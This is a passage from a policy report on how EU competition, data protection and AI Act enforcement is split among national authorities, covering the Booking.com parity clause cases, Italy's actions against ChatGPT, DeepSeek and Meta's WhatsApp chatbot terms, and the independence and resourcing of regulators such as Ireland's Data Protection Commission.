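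The heads of the authorities nevertheless concluded that allowing narrow clauses and banning them both "go in the right direction", according to the European Competition Network's *Outcome of the meeting of ECN DGs on 17-02-2017* (2017). This diplomatic wording left the disagreement unresolved. But they also introduced an early warning system for cases that raise new issues, so that authorities could discuss them before taking firm positions.

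### How the disagreement ended

German courts also disagreed about the ban on Booking.com's narrow clause. The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court annulled the ban in 2019 because it accepted the free-riding argument. The Federal Court of Justice restored the ban in 2021, partly because of evidence that Booking.com had strengthened its position in Germany after it stopped using the clause there.

None of the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. The question reached that court only because Booking.com sued in Amsterdam in 2020 for a declaration that its clauses were lawful, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The company argued that the clauses were "ancillary restraints", meaning restrictions that a legitimate business cannot operate without and that therefore fall outside the ban in Article 101.

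In September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument for both wide and narrow clauses. It held in *Online accommodation reservation platforms* (2024) that even narrow clauses "do not appear to be objectively necessary" for a platform's economic survival. The ruling did not make every parity clause illegal, and the law firm Garrigues explains that authorities and courts must still assess such clauses under the ordinary rules on anticompetitive agreements.

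The Digital Markets Act settled the matter more completely for Booking.com. It forbids designated "gatekeepers" to stop business users from offering different prices on other platforms or their own websites. The Commission designated Booking.com in May 2024, and the company had to comply from November. Expedia is not a gatekeeper, so its clauses remain subject to competition law and any national bans.

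Uniform treatment of Booking.com therefore came nine years after the first commitments, through a new law with a single enforcer rather than through the network's procedures.

It is hard to know how typical this is. In the interviews by Steppe and colleagues, about 8% of the lawyers who assessed the regulation's overall performance mentioned the hotel cases, and complaints about inconsistent decisions mostly concerned those cases. Serious splits may be rare, but the hotel cases were unusually easy to compare because one company used the same clause everywhere. Hardly anyone will notice if two authorities reach different decisions on similar but not identical contracts by two local firms.

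### Stricter national laws

Authorities decided the hotel cases differently because the common rule was unclear. Other differences exist because Article 3(2) of Regulation 1/2003 allows national law to be stricter than EU law on single-firm conduct.

Fifteen of the 27 member states have such rules, according to national authorities' answers to Steppe and colleagues. At least nine of the fifteen cover abuse of economic dependence, where a firm exploits a supplier or customer that has no realistic alternative. The firm does not have to dominate the whole market.

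Germany has gone furthest. Section 19a of its competition act, in force since 2021, gives the Bundeskartellamt special powers over companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". In October 2023, it used section 19a to make binding Google's commitments to give users more choice over how Google combines their data across services. Most other national authorities had no comparable power. The Bundeskartellamt wants to keep the section because EU law may not adequately cover some conduct by single firms, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026).

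Critics see this as fragmentation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, argues in its comments to the Commission that parallel national rules multiply compliance costs and may punish firms twice. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, proposes making Article 102 the upper limit for national law in its *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025). Large technology firms would be among the main beneficiaries of such a limit.

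The German investigation of Booking.com, which ICLE cites as an example, is a poor argument for changing Article 3(2). The Bundeskartellamt and the German courts found that Booking.com's clauses broke EU competition law itself, so a ban on stricter national rules would not have stopped authorities from reaching different decisions.

The stricter laws may also matter less in practice than their number suggests. Comte (2025), in *EU countries defend power to hit abusive companies that don’t dominate market*, reported that the French, German and Austrian authorities consider it essential to have the power to act against non-dominant firms, although authorities have rarely used it in recent years.

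### Procedure and priorities

Procedure is another source of divergence. In the European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback on the evaluation of Regulations 1/2003* (2024), national authorities mention differences in standards of evidence, time limits and the calculation of fines.

National time limits can change the outcome of a case. Romania's authority fined Whiteland, a food distributor, for an anticompetitive agreement, but a Bucharest court annulled the fine because the authority had taken too long. As the courts then read Romanian law, opening an investigation restarted the five-year limit, but later steps did not. In a Commission case, those later steps would have restarted it. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a national limit if it creates a systemic risk that infringements will go unpunished. The 2018 directive on national authorities' powers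 has since narrowed some of the procedural differences but did not create a common procedure.

Authorities also choose which cases to pursue. After the hotel monitoring exercise, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, then still a member of the network, decided "not to prioritise further investigation" of hotel pricing for the time being (*Online travel agents*, 2017). The Bundeskartellamt, which had taken part in the same exercise, still had an open investigation of Expedia's clause.

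An authority's decision not to investigate is often sensible, since it cannot pursue every case. But for the firm, that decision has the same effect as a finding that its conduct is lawful, at least until another authority investigates. The network can affect these decisions. Some national authorities told the Commission that they may be reluctant to commit staff to a case if they think the Commission could take it over.

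### What national courts do with the decisions

National courts' appeal procedures vary far more than the authorities' powers. EU law leaves almost all the details to the member states, including whether specialist judges hear the case, which grounds of appeal the courts allow and how closely they examine the authority's reasoning. The German dispute over Booking.com, in which two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same decision, suggests how much the outcome can depend on the court that hears the appeal.

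Brook and Rodger have assembled the best evidence on how these courts work. With 28 teams of national experts, they collected the 5,707 judgments mentioned earlier on appeals against national authorities' decisions, more than 300 a year across the 27 member states and the United Kingdom. For each judgment, the teams recorded details such as the court, the judges, the law applied, the grounds of appeal and whether they succeeded, and the final outcome.

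The researchers found significant differences in how courts review decisions and in the results. In many judgments, courts gave little thought to how EU and national law relate, and courts in most countries rarely referred questions to the Court of Justice. The researchers doubt that many national courts have helped keep EU competition law uniform and effective, which was their role under Regulation 1/2003.

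The database is much better evidence on the courts than a survey of lawyers' impressions, but different outcomes alone do not prove divergence. Firms may win more appeals in one country than in another because the judges are stricter, because the authority brought weaker cases, or because firms chose different kinds of decisions to appeal. Researchers would have to match cases with similar facts to separate these explanations, and competition cases are rarely similar enough. The scarcity of references to the Court of Justice is stronger evidence, because those references are the main way to correct a national court's reading of EU law.

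### The Commission's verdict on its own system

When the Commission published its evaluation of Regulation 1/2003 in September 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, called the system "a resounding success" in a statement carried by the news site EU Reporter.

The evaluation found that authorities had applied the EU rules uniformly overall. However, the European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) summarises the evaluation's concern that the growing number of stricter national laws on single-firm conduct may weaken coherent enforcement.

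The Commission's competition department led this evaluation of its own regime, and most of the evidence came from people who work within the system. The national authorities also called the regulation a great success, but they owe much of their power to it. The findings may still be right. For instance, officials had little reason to exaggerate the problem of stricter national laws, unless they wanted more control over those laws. But the favourable verdict on uniformity needs more outside support.

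The evaluation is weakest on the courts. Brook and Rodger note that the Commission's reviews after five, ten and twenty years largely overlooked how national judicial review works in practice, as did the EU's Court of Auditors. Reviews with so little on appeals cannot establish that firms ultimately get the same treatment under the same rule. The available evidence better supports the narrower claim that authorities mostly agree where the case law is settled, and that the network has no reliable way to make them agree elsewhere.

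### The case for letting authorities differ

Uniform enforcement has a drawback if everyone applies the wrong rule. If the Commission had taken over the hotel cases in 2015 and accepted narrow clauses for the whole EU, nobody would have seen how Booking.com performed in Germany without them. That experience was direct evidence against the claim that the platform needed such clauses, and the German Federal Court of Justice used it.

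The different decisions amounted to an unplanned and messy experiment. The 2016 monitoring produced weak results because the changes were recent and overlapped. For a useful comparison, authorities must collect data before a rule changes and wait long enough afterwards, and someone must be willing to abandon the approach that does worse. Meanwhile, people in some countries live with the worse rule. If the German approach was right, Italian and Swedish hotels spent years under a restriction they should not have faced.

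Local markets can also justify different rules. Two groups sell most of Finland's groceries, and Finnish law treats a grocery firm with at least 30% of the market as dominant. The same threshold might make little sense for restaurants in Rome. The different decisions on hotel clauses had much less to do with local conditions.

### Which differences would recur in AI cases

In AI cases, national authorities could diverge mainly over products that other firms build on frontier models, and over how organisations use them.

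Stricter national laws should cause less inconsistency under the AI Act than in competition law, because the act generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, with exceptions such as laws that protect workers when employers use AI. Fines will probably still differ, because each state writes its own penalty rules below the act's ceilings. Priorities will differ as well. An authority with two technical specialists might spend a year on a faulty exam-marking tool and never look at a chatbot that gives tenants bad legal advice.

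National courts, often with little technical experience, will hear appeals against national AI decisions. Member states must report AI fines and related court cases to the Commission, but that duty does not seem to cover a judgment that overturns a product withdrawal order when no fine was involved. The Commission could therefore miss some of the rulings that matter most for safety.

Unclear law is likely to be the largest source of divergence. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risks must be "acceptable". Courts have issued almost no judgments on what these words require. Two careful authorities could test the same medical triage tool, find that it misses 2% of emergencies, and disagree about whether that is acceptable. Official standards can narrow the range of answers, but someone still has to decide what rate of missed emergencies to accept.

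Technical testing can also lead authorities to different decisions by chance, a problem competition authorities rarely face. Suppose two authorities agree that a hiring tool may wrongly reject at most 6% of qualified older applicants, and the tool's true rate is 5%. If each runs 400 test applications, each has about a 15% probability of measuring a rate above 6% by chance. The probability that one passes the tool and the other fails it is then 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about one in four, even though they apply the same standard. With 10,000 test applications each, they would almost never disagree for this reason.

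Shared test methods and larger samples would remove much of that disagreement, and authorities could adopt them without waiting for a court. They would still need some freedom to test for local problems. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon when asked in English might answer the same request in Estonian, and an authority in Tallinn is more likely to discover this.

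## What national authorities have done about frontier AI services

National authorities acted against leading AI services before anyone could enforce the AI Act against those services. They used data protection law against ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Meta and X, and competition law to challenge Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp. In the data protection cases, how closely the authorities worked together depended mostly on whether the company had a base in the EU.

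### Italy blocks ChatGPT

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the one-stop shop did not prevent any national authority from acting against it. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports about the fault, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data, citing the leak, doubts about the legal basis for training the model, and the lack of age checks. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

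No other EU authority blocked the service. The Spanish and French authorities opened investigations, and German authorities sent OpenAI questions. Poland's authority began an investigation in September after a privacy researcher complained, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*.

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it on 28 April, after the Garante agreed to suspend the ban in return for changes. OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The Italian order therefore improved the product in other European countries without any joint decision.

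The European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT task force two weeks after the Italian order to coordinate national investigations. The task force, which had no power to decide cases, published its preliminary views in May 2024, almost 14 months after the order. It had agreed on a common questionnaire for OpenAI and on a few points of law, including that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for data protection, and that warning people that answers may be wrong was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule.

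### The fine on OpenAI and the Rome judgment

The Garante continued its investigation alone. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" (quoted in ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It then referred the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Dublin during the investigation (Chambers, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025).

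On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal and that the judge annulled the decision on the first, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment in the EU before the final decision. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main establishment on 15 February 2024, more than eight months before the Garante's decision.

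The Garante argued that the one-stop shop applied only to continuing infringements, so Italy could still punish infringements that had ended before OpenAI moved. The judge replied that a court would then have to examine the merits of a case before it could decide which authority had jurisdiction.

That objection is sensible, but the resulting rule favours companies that move quickly, because opening a genuine European headquarters also takes unfinished cases away from the other authorities. OpenAI's motives are uncertain, and the judge made no finding on them. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak but before the Italian ban, which suggests it had already planned the move.

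The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. Other authorities had already transferred their files to the Irish authority, which is now responsible for deciding that question. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This is slightly too harsh, since the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. But three years after the leak, no authority had a decision in force on whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.

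### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also had no EU establishment when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

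Ireland's authority asked DeepSeek about its handling of Irish users' data, and France's authority, the CNIL, said it would question the company. Neither imposed a ban that winter. Irish users could therefore download an app that Italians could not, although the GDPR protected both and DeepSeek handled their data in the same way.

Berlin's data protection commissioner led Germany's response to DeepSeek. In May 2025 she asked the company to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app from German app stores. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act's notice procedure. The notice required the two companies to review the report, but not to remove the app. A fine would have been difficult to collect because DeepSeek had no assets in Germany.

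TikTok's case also concerned data transfers to China, but the company has an establishment in Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded its inquiry in April 2025 with the agreement of the other authorities, and its decision applied throughout the EU. The inquiry took more than three years, whereas Italy stopped DeepSeek within days.

In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board extended the ChatGPT task force's remit to AI enforcement in general. National authorities could then exchange information about DeepSeek, but each still had to decide how to act in its own country.

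The Italian ban applied to DeepSeek's service, not the model behind it. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so an Italian company could download them and run the model on its own computers, or use it through an American cloud provider, without sending data to China.

### Europeans' posts as training data

Meta and X both have Irish establishments, and both faced disputes over training on their users' posts. In 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train its models on their public posts unless they objected. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan across the EU at the request of Ireland's authority.

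X had already started training its Grok models on public posts. In August 2024 the Irish authority took X to the High Court in Dublin, using an emergency power for the first time. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that promise permanent.

The Irish authority also asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position on AI training. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, about three months later. It covers three questions that matter to every developer of large models:

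- **Whether a model contains personal data.** A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant. Authorities must assess this case by case.
- **Whether training needs consent.** A company can rely on its "legitimate interests" instead if it pursues a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and does not override people's rights.
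- **What happens if the training was unlawful.** Authorities can impose fines or restrictions and, if lesser measures would not work, order the company to erase the dataset or even the model.

The power to order erasure is striking, because national authorities have no such power over frontier models under the AI Act.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training its AI models on 27 May. On 21 May the Irish authority noted that Meta had made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and asked Meta to report in October on the safeguards. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction, because its preliminary view was that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany, but dropped it on 27 May after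 the Irish assessment and the Cologne ruling.

The opinion probably contributed to this agreement, since it gave all three the same legal test. But Cologne's ruling was only preliminary, and Hamburg's withdrawal is stronger evidence that a separate German ban had become hard to justify than that Hamburg's doubts had gone. PPC Land mentions a March 2026 review of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions, which found that authorities disagreed deeply about the legal basis for training.

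EU users had the same protection throughout, because Meta had one plan for the EU and one lead authority. This arrangement also delayed the plan by eleven months across the whole Union. Meta resumed its plan in the autumn of 2024 in the United Kingdom, which was by then outside the system.

### Grok's images

The next dispute over Grok concerned sexualised images of real people, including children, that users of X were prompting it to make around the start of 2026. The European Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation in January. On 17 February Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its own EU-wide inquiry into X's European company. It said it is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing the data, built privacy protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand.

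This was the authority's second inquiry into Grok. The first, opened in April 2025, concerned the training data. Meanwhile, French criminal investigators raided X's Paris offices and the United Kingdom's data protection regulator began an investigation (European Business Magazine, *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes*, 2026).

Several enforcers were therefore investigating the same images under different laws. The Commission can examine whether X managed the risks of its platform, the Irish authority whether X handled personal data lawfully, and French prosecutors whether anyone committed a crime. Because they apply different rules, they are unlikely to issue conflicting rulings on the same one. But X might satisfy the Irish authority by changing how it handles photographs of real people without convincing the Commission that the platform is safe.

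### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The best-documented case concerns competition law. In March 2025 Meta added its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp without users asking for it. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation in July, working closely with the Commission, and searched Meta's Italian offices. It suspected Meta of abusing WhatsApp's dominance, contrary to Article 102, by steering users towards its own chatbot.

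On 15 October Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar new general-purpose chatbots and require existing ones to leave by 15 January 2026. The Italian authority added the new terms to its case on 25 November. On 4 December the Commission opened an investigation covering the European Economic Area except Italy, which it left out to avoid overlapping with the Italian proceedings (SCL, *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy*). According to Quartz (2026), the Commission acted on complaints from three companies, including the developer of the Poke.com assistant.

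On 24 December 2025, the Italian Competition Authority announced that Meta must suspend the terms immediately because they might do serious and irreparable harm before the investigation ended (*Meta AI*, 2025). The authority took only a month to impose this interim measure, but the order covered only effects in Italy. Meta therefore kept rival chatbots available to Italian phone numbers and blocked them elsewhere (Hirst, *Meta sticks with AI chatbot ban, with carveout for Italy*, 2026).

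Italian users soon lost part of that advantage. Meta said it would charge chatbot developers in Italy about €0.057 per message from 16 February, according to ChatAI's *Meta to Charge Developers for AI Chatbots on WhatsApp in Italy* (2026). A user who received 20 replies a day would cost the developer about €34 a month in fees, which few free services could afford.

The Commission sent Meta its first charges on 9 February. On 4 March Meta replaced the ban with a fee. The Commission found that the fee had the same effect as the ban and issued further charges on 15 April (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). On the same day it extended its investigation to Italy, in cooperation with the Italian authority.

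The Italian authority then had to give up the case under the takeover rule, and it closed its proceedings on 8 June, according to Radiocor's *Meta*. The next day, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access across the European Economic Area within five working days. The timing suggests the two enforcers planned the handover so that Italy would not be left without an order.

| Period in 2026 | Rival chatbots for Italian numbers | Rival chatbots elsewhere in the EU |
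|---|---|---|
| 15 January to 15 February | Allowed without the new fee | Blocked |
| 16 February to 3 March | Allowed for a fee, as Meta had announced | Blocked |
| 4 March to early June | Allowed for a fee | Allowed for a fee |
| From mid-June | Free access under the Commission's order | Free access under the Commission's order |

The table leaves out one month of free access that Meta offered in May while it was trying to settle the dispute.

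Meta objects that the order gives "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" free use of a product that European businesses pay for, as Chan reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta appealed to the General Court in August. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their traffic strained its systems, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order can last until June 2029. Teresa Ribera (2026), the Commission's competition chief, hopes to decide the main case before then.

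The Commission may not have taken up one part of the Italian case. That case began with Meta AI being built into WhatsApp, but the Commission's announcements in April and June describe only the restrictions on rival chatbots. If the Commission's case does not cover the built-in chatbot, the Italian authority could in principle still pursue that conduct, but it has closed its file.

### What early national action achieved

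Two Italian authorities were the first to act against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's WhatsApp terms. That supports the argument for having many enforcers, because a single enforcer might have waited in all three cases. But the benefit came largely from one country. If Italy's authorities had been short of staff or more cautious, the 26 other national enforcers might have made little difference.

Early national action most clearly led to a common result in the WhatsApp case. The Commission's order came five and a half months after Italy's and protected competitors better because it also dealt with the fee. Italy probably sped up the Commission's order by showing that an interim order was feasible, but the Commission had received its own complaints and might have acted anyway. The ChatGPT ban led to a task force within two weeks and to common preliminary views after almost 14 months, but not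 to a joint decision. In the DeepSeek case, the authorities exchanged information but kept using different measures.

Unequal treatment lasted four weeks for ChatGPT and seven weeks for the WhatsApp ban, which is a small drawback if the early order turns out to be right. The handling of the investigations afterwards is a more serious weakness. The Garante lost its fine on OpenAI because it took 19 months to finish, while the Italian competition authority agreed a transfer with the Commission and had an EU-wide order to replace its own.

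None of these cases required an authority to judge whether a model was dangerous, for example whether it could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The Garante checked OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, and the Commission examined whether Meta was shutting out competitors. A chatbot that gave such dangerous help could still comply fully with the GDPR, and the Commission's WhatsApp order would help it reach more users.

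## Independence, capture and resources

When an authority doesn't act against a powerful company, outsiders usually can't tell why. The company may have won over the officials, a minister may have told them to hold back, or they may have had nobody who could do the work. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Extra money helps an authority that has no engineers, but it does little for one whose head expects to lose the job after an unwelcome decision.

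### Telling the causes apart

Influence by firms should show up as unequal treatment. An authority that is only short of staff will be slow with everybody, including small firms that have no lobbyists. Large cases also take longer for legitimate reasons, so the gap between large and small cases should be compared across authorities. Suppose one authority needs 30 months for a large developer and 10 for a small firm, while another needs 24 and 8. Both take three times as long on the large case, which suggests that such cases are harder. If the first authority needed 60 months and 10, a staff shortage would be a poor explanation. Records of meetings, or drafts that became milder after a company's visit, would strengthen the suspicion of influence.

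When a government directs an authority, the signs are different. Cases stall before an election or a trade negotiation, state-owned firms escape enforcement, or the government replaces the authority's head soon after a decision it disliked. A government can also cut the authority's budget, which makes political control look like a lack of staff. The timing of the cut and whether other agencies also lost money help distinguish the two.

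A real shortage of staff or skill usually shows up as long backlogs and decisions that courts annul for procedural mistakes, and it should ease when resources grow. If an authority's budget doubles and it still takes no more action against large firms several years later, something else is probably wrong.

None of these tests is conclusive. An authority may in good faith have read the law differently from its critics, and some companies that go unpunished have done nothing unlawful.

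### Why competition authorities needed guarantees

Regulation 1/2003 gave national competition authorities the power to apply EU law but left their design to the member states. A government could comply by giving the task to a small office that answered to a minister. This mattered because national authorities take most of the decisions. The European Commission identified these weaknesses in its ten-year review in 2014 and proposed a directive in 2017.

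The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2018) states in its preamble that many authorities lacked effective tools to find evidence or fine firms, and that many lacked the money, staff or operational independence to do their job. It adds that in some countries a firm could escape a fine by restructuring, and that in most member states a firm active across borders could avoid paying if it had no legal presence in the country that fined it.

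These weaknesses also affected the stronger authorities, because one badly equipped authority can spoil another's case. For example, if the Dutch authority needs documents from an office abroad for a cartel investigation, it can ask its counterpart there to search the office, but that helps only if the counterpart has adequate search powers.

Article 4 of the directive bars officials who handle EU competition cases from seeking or taking instructions from firms or governments. A government may still issue general policy rules that do not concern a specific case or sector inquiry. It can dismiss decision-makers only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job or have committed serious misconduct, and national law must define both in advance. Authorities may set their own priorities. Former officials must stay away for a reasonable period from cases that could create a conflict of interest.

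Article 5 requires each state to give its authority enough qualified staff, money and technology, and to let it decide how to spend its budget. Authorities must also publish periodic reports on appointments, dismissals and changes in their resources. Outsiders need these facts to tell a political purge from a general budget cut. The preamble adds that fines should not finance an authority directly, since officials would then profit from finding infringements.

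The directive puts no number on "sufficient", and finance ministries still decide the total. Some governments were also slow to put the directive into national law. The deadline was 4 February 2021, but Poland's bill had not reached its parliament more than a year later, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2021 Poland* (2022). Poland changed its law in 2023.

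### Sped-Pro and the Polish authority

By then, the Polish authority's independence had come before the EU courts. Sped-Pro, a Polish freight forwarder, used rail transport from PKP Cargo, which the Polish state controlled. In November 2016 it complained to the Commission that PKP Cargo had abused a dominant position by refusing it a multi-year contract on market terms. The Commission rejected the complaint in August 2019, mainly because it considered the Polish authority best placed to examine it. Sped-Pro replied that neither that authority nor the Polish courts were independent enough to do so.

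The General Court annulled the Commission's decision in February 2022. According to the Court's *The General Court annuls the decision of the Commission rejecting a complaint* (2022), the judges accepted the Commission's ordinary reasons, which were that the conduct mostly concerned the Polish market and that the Polish authority knew the rail sector well. They annulled the decision because of how the Commission had handled the doubts about independence.

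The Commission had borrowed a test from a 2018 judgment on European arrest warrants, in which a court had to decide whether to send a suspect to a country whose judges might not be independent. The test has two steps:

1. Do systemic or generalised deficiencies in the country create a real risk of an unfair trial?
2. Does this particular person face that risk, given the circumstances of the case?

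The General Court agreed that the test also suits competition complaints, because cooperation between competition authorities likewise depends on mutual trust. But it found that the Commission had not carried out the second step properly. Sped-Pro had submitted evidence that the head of the Polish authority depended on the government, that the authority had been lenient towards PKP Cargo, and that the Public Prosecutor General had challenged the authority's decisions about the company. It added that PKP Cargo's parent belonged to an association that promoted the government's judicial reforms. The Commission called all this unsubstantiated without examining it. Pérez de Lamo (2022), in *Mutual Trust and Rule-of-Law Considerations in EU Competition Law*, emphasises that the Commission must now examine such evidence in concrete detail before it sends a complainant to a national authority.

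The court did not find that the Polish authority was biased. The evidence also shows how hard it is to identify the cause of leniency when the state owns the company, because favouring the company also benefits the government. The alleged leniency alone could have had any cause, but the prosecutor's challenges suggest that the state was putting pressure on an authority that had made at least some decisions the state disliked.

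A legal commentary carried by PYMNTS called the judgment seminal because the court openly questioned whether authorities in countries where the rule of law is deteriorating can enforce EU law effectively. The judgment's practical effect is narrower, because a complainant must bring specific evidence and the Commission can still reject the complaint after examining it. For most AI systems, the Commission does not have that choice, because it cannot take over a national authority's case.

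### The dispute over the Irish regulator

In data protection, the argument about independence has centred on Ireland, where the largest cases are concentrated. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties accuses the country's Data Protection Commission of leniency. The Council's best-known figure, which The Independent reported, is that other authorities had overruled 75% of the regulator's decisions in EU-wide cases.

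That percentage comes from a small number of decisions, but the individual cases support it. In the WhatsApp case, the European Data Protection Board's ruling added at least €175 million to the fine that Ireland had proposed. The Irish regulator's draft decision on Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States contained no fine. The board insisted on one, and in May 2023 the regulator set it at €1.2 billion. These two interventions by other authorities therefore account for about a third of the €4.04 billion in GDPR fines that Ireland had imposed by January 2026.

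The regulator's defenders point to the same total of fines, imposed on companies that contest almost every step in court. Several of its disagreements with the board concerned points of law that no court had settled. The regulator has also become tougher without being forced to. Other authorities raised no objections to its fines of €310 million on LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million on TikTok in 2025.

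A lack of staff explains part of the record. The regulator had about 30 employees in 2014 and nearly 200 by the end of 2022, and it made most of its large decisions after that growth. But although a shortage slows investigations, it does not explain why finished drafts proposed milder penalties than other authorities wanted.

The milder drafts could reflect influence by the companies, concern for an economy that depends on them, or a more cautious reading of the law. The campaign group noyb has criticised a series of meetings in which the regulator and Facebook discussed the company's plans for complying with the GDPR. Regulators often hold such meetings, so the meetings do not prove that Facebook controlled the regulator. In September 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of three data protection commissioners, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained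 to the European Commission. Having worked for Meta does not prove bias either, but the appointment made it harder for the regulator to persuade its critics that it is independent.

The public record supports the charge that the regulator was too lenient in several early cases, at least by its peers' standards, but it does not establish why it was lenient.

### What Article 70 guarantees

*Article 70* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" and their members to avoid any action incompatible with their duties. It gives the authorities few of the specific protections that competition authorities received in 2018.

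| Safeguard | Competition authorities, Directive 2019/1 | AI authorities, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from government or firms | Officials may not seek or take them | No express ban |
| Dismissal | Only for unfitness or serious misconduct, defined in advance | No rule |
| Appointment | Clear and transparent procedure in national law | No rule |
| Budget | Authority decides how to spend it | No rule on who decides |
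| Staff | Enough qualified people | Enough permanently available people, with expertise in listed fields |
| Reporting | Public reports on resources, appointments and dismissals | Report to the Commission on money and staff every two years |

A court could still interpret the word "independently" in Article 70 of the AI Act as a ban on government instructions. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that Germany's regional governments could not supervise the data protection authorities responsible for private companies, because EU law required those authorities to act with "complete independence". Article 70 lacks the word "complete", so a government could argue that it permits some supervision. If a minister calls with instructions, an official at an AI authority therefore has a much weaker legal basis for refusing them than an official at the competition authority.

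Article 70 sets stricter requirements for skills. Staff must together have an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and know the relevant standards and law. Governments must reassess these needs every year. They report on resources to the Commission, which passes the reports to the AI Board for discussion. The board can recommend improvements but cannot require governments to fund them.

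Such people are hard to hire. Parisini and Dervishaj (2025), in *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, note that authorities must compete with private employers who can often pay more. National authorities can get some help from the act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Authorities may have to pay for the panel's advice, though the 2026 amendment ties the fees to what the Commission pays.

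### Late designations and two thousand authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, 13 had not announced their choices and 21 had not submitted a national law implementing the arrangements, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of official and press sources. The survey attributes the delays to disputes between national bodies over how to divide powers, slow parliaments, and political events such as Germany's early election. None of these causes suggests that AI companies had captured the process.

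Progress afterwards was slow, and only eight contact points were listed in March 2026. In April, Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy, of 19 countries surveyed, had national AI laws in force. Nine other EU countries had proposals. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council give the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Governments that missed their own deadline therefore helped give companies 16 more months to meet those duties for systems such as hiring tools.

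CMS counted roughly 2,000 market surveillance authorities on the EU's initial list, which seems hard to reconcile with these figures, but they are largely existing bodies that already check other products. The AI Act relies on them when a product they supervise contains AI, and they cover 38 product categories, from toys and lifts to fertilisers and fireworks. CMS's examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The total also includes financial supervisors, data protection authorities and some judicial and electoral bodies.

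The 2,000 figure therefore counts the bodies that may have to apply the act, and gives almost no indication of how many can test an AI system. Many of these bodies may never open an AI case, so sharing a few specialists within each country would make more sense than requiring Europe's governments to find 2,000 full-time specialists, one for each body. CMS separately counts 208 authorities that protect fundamental rights, with 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain and one each in Hungary and Latvia. These authorities can request documents about AI systems but are not included in the 2,000.

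### How some countries have organised supervision

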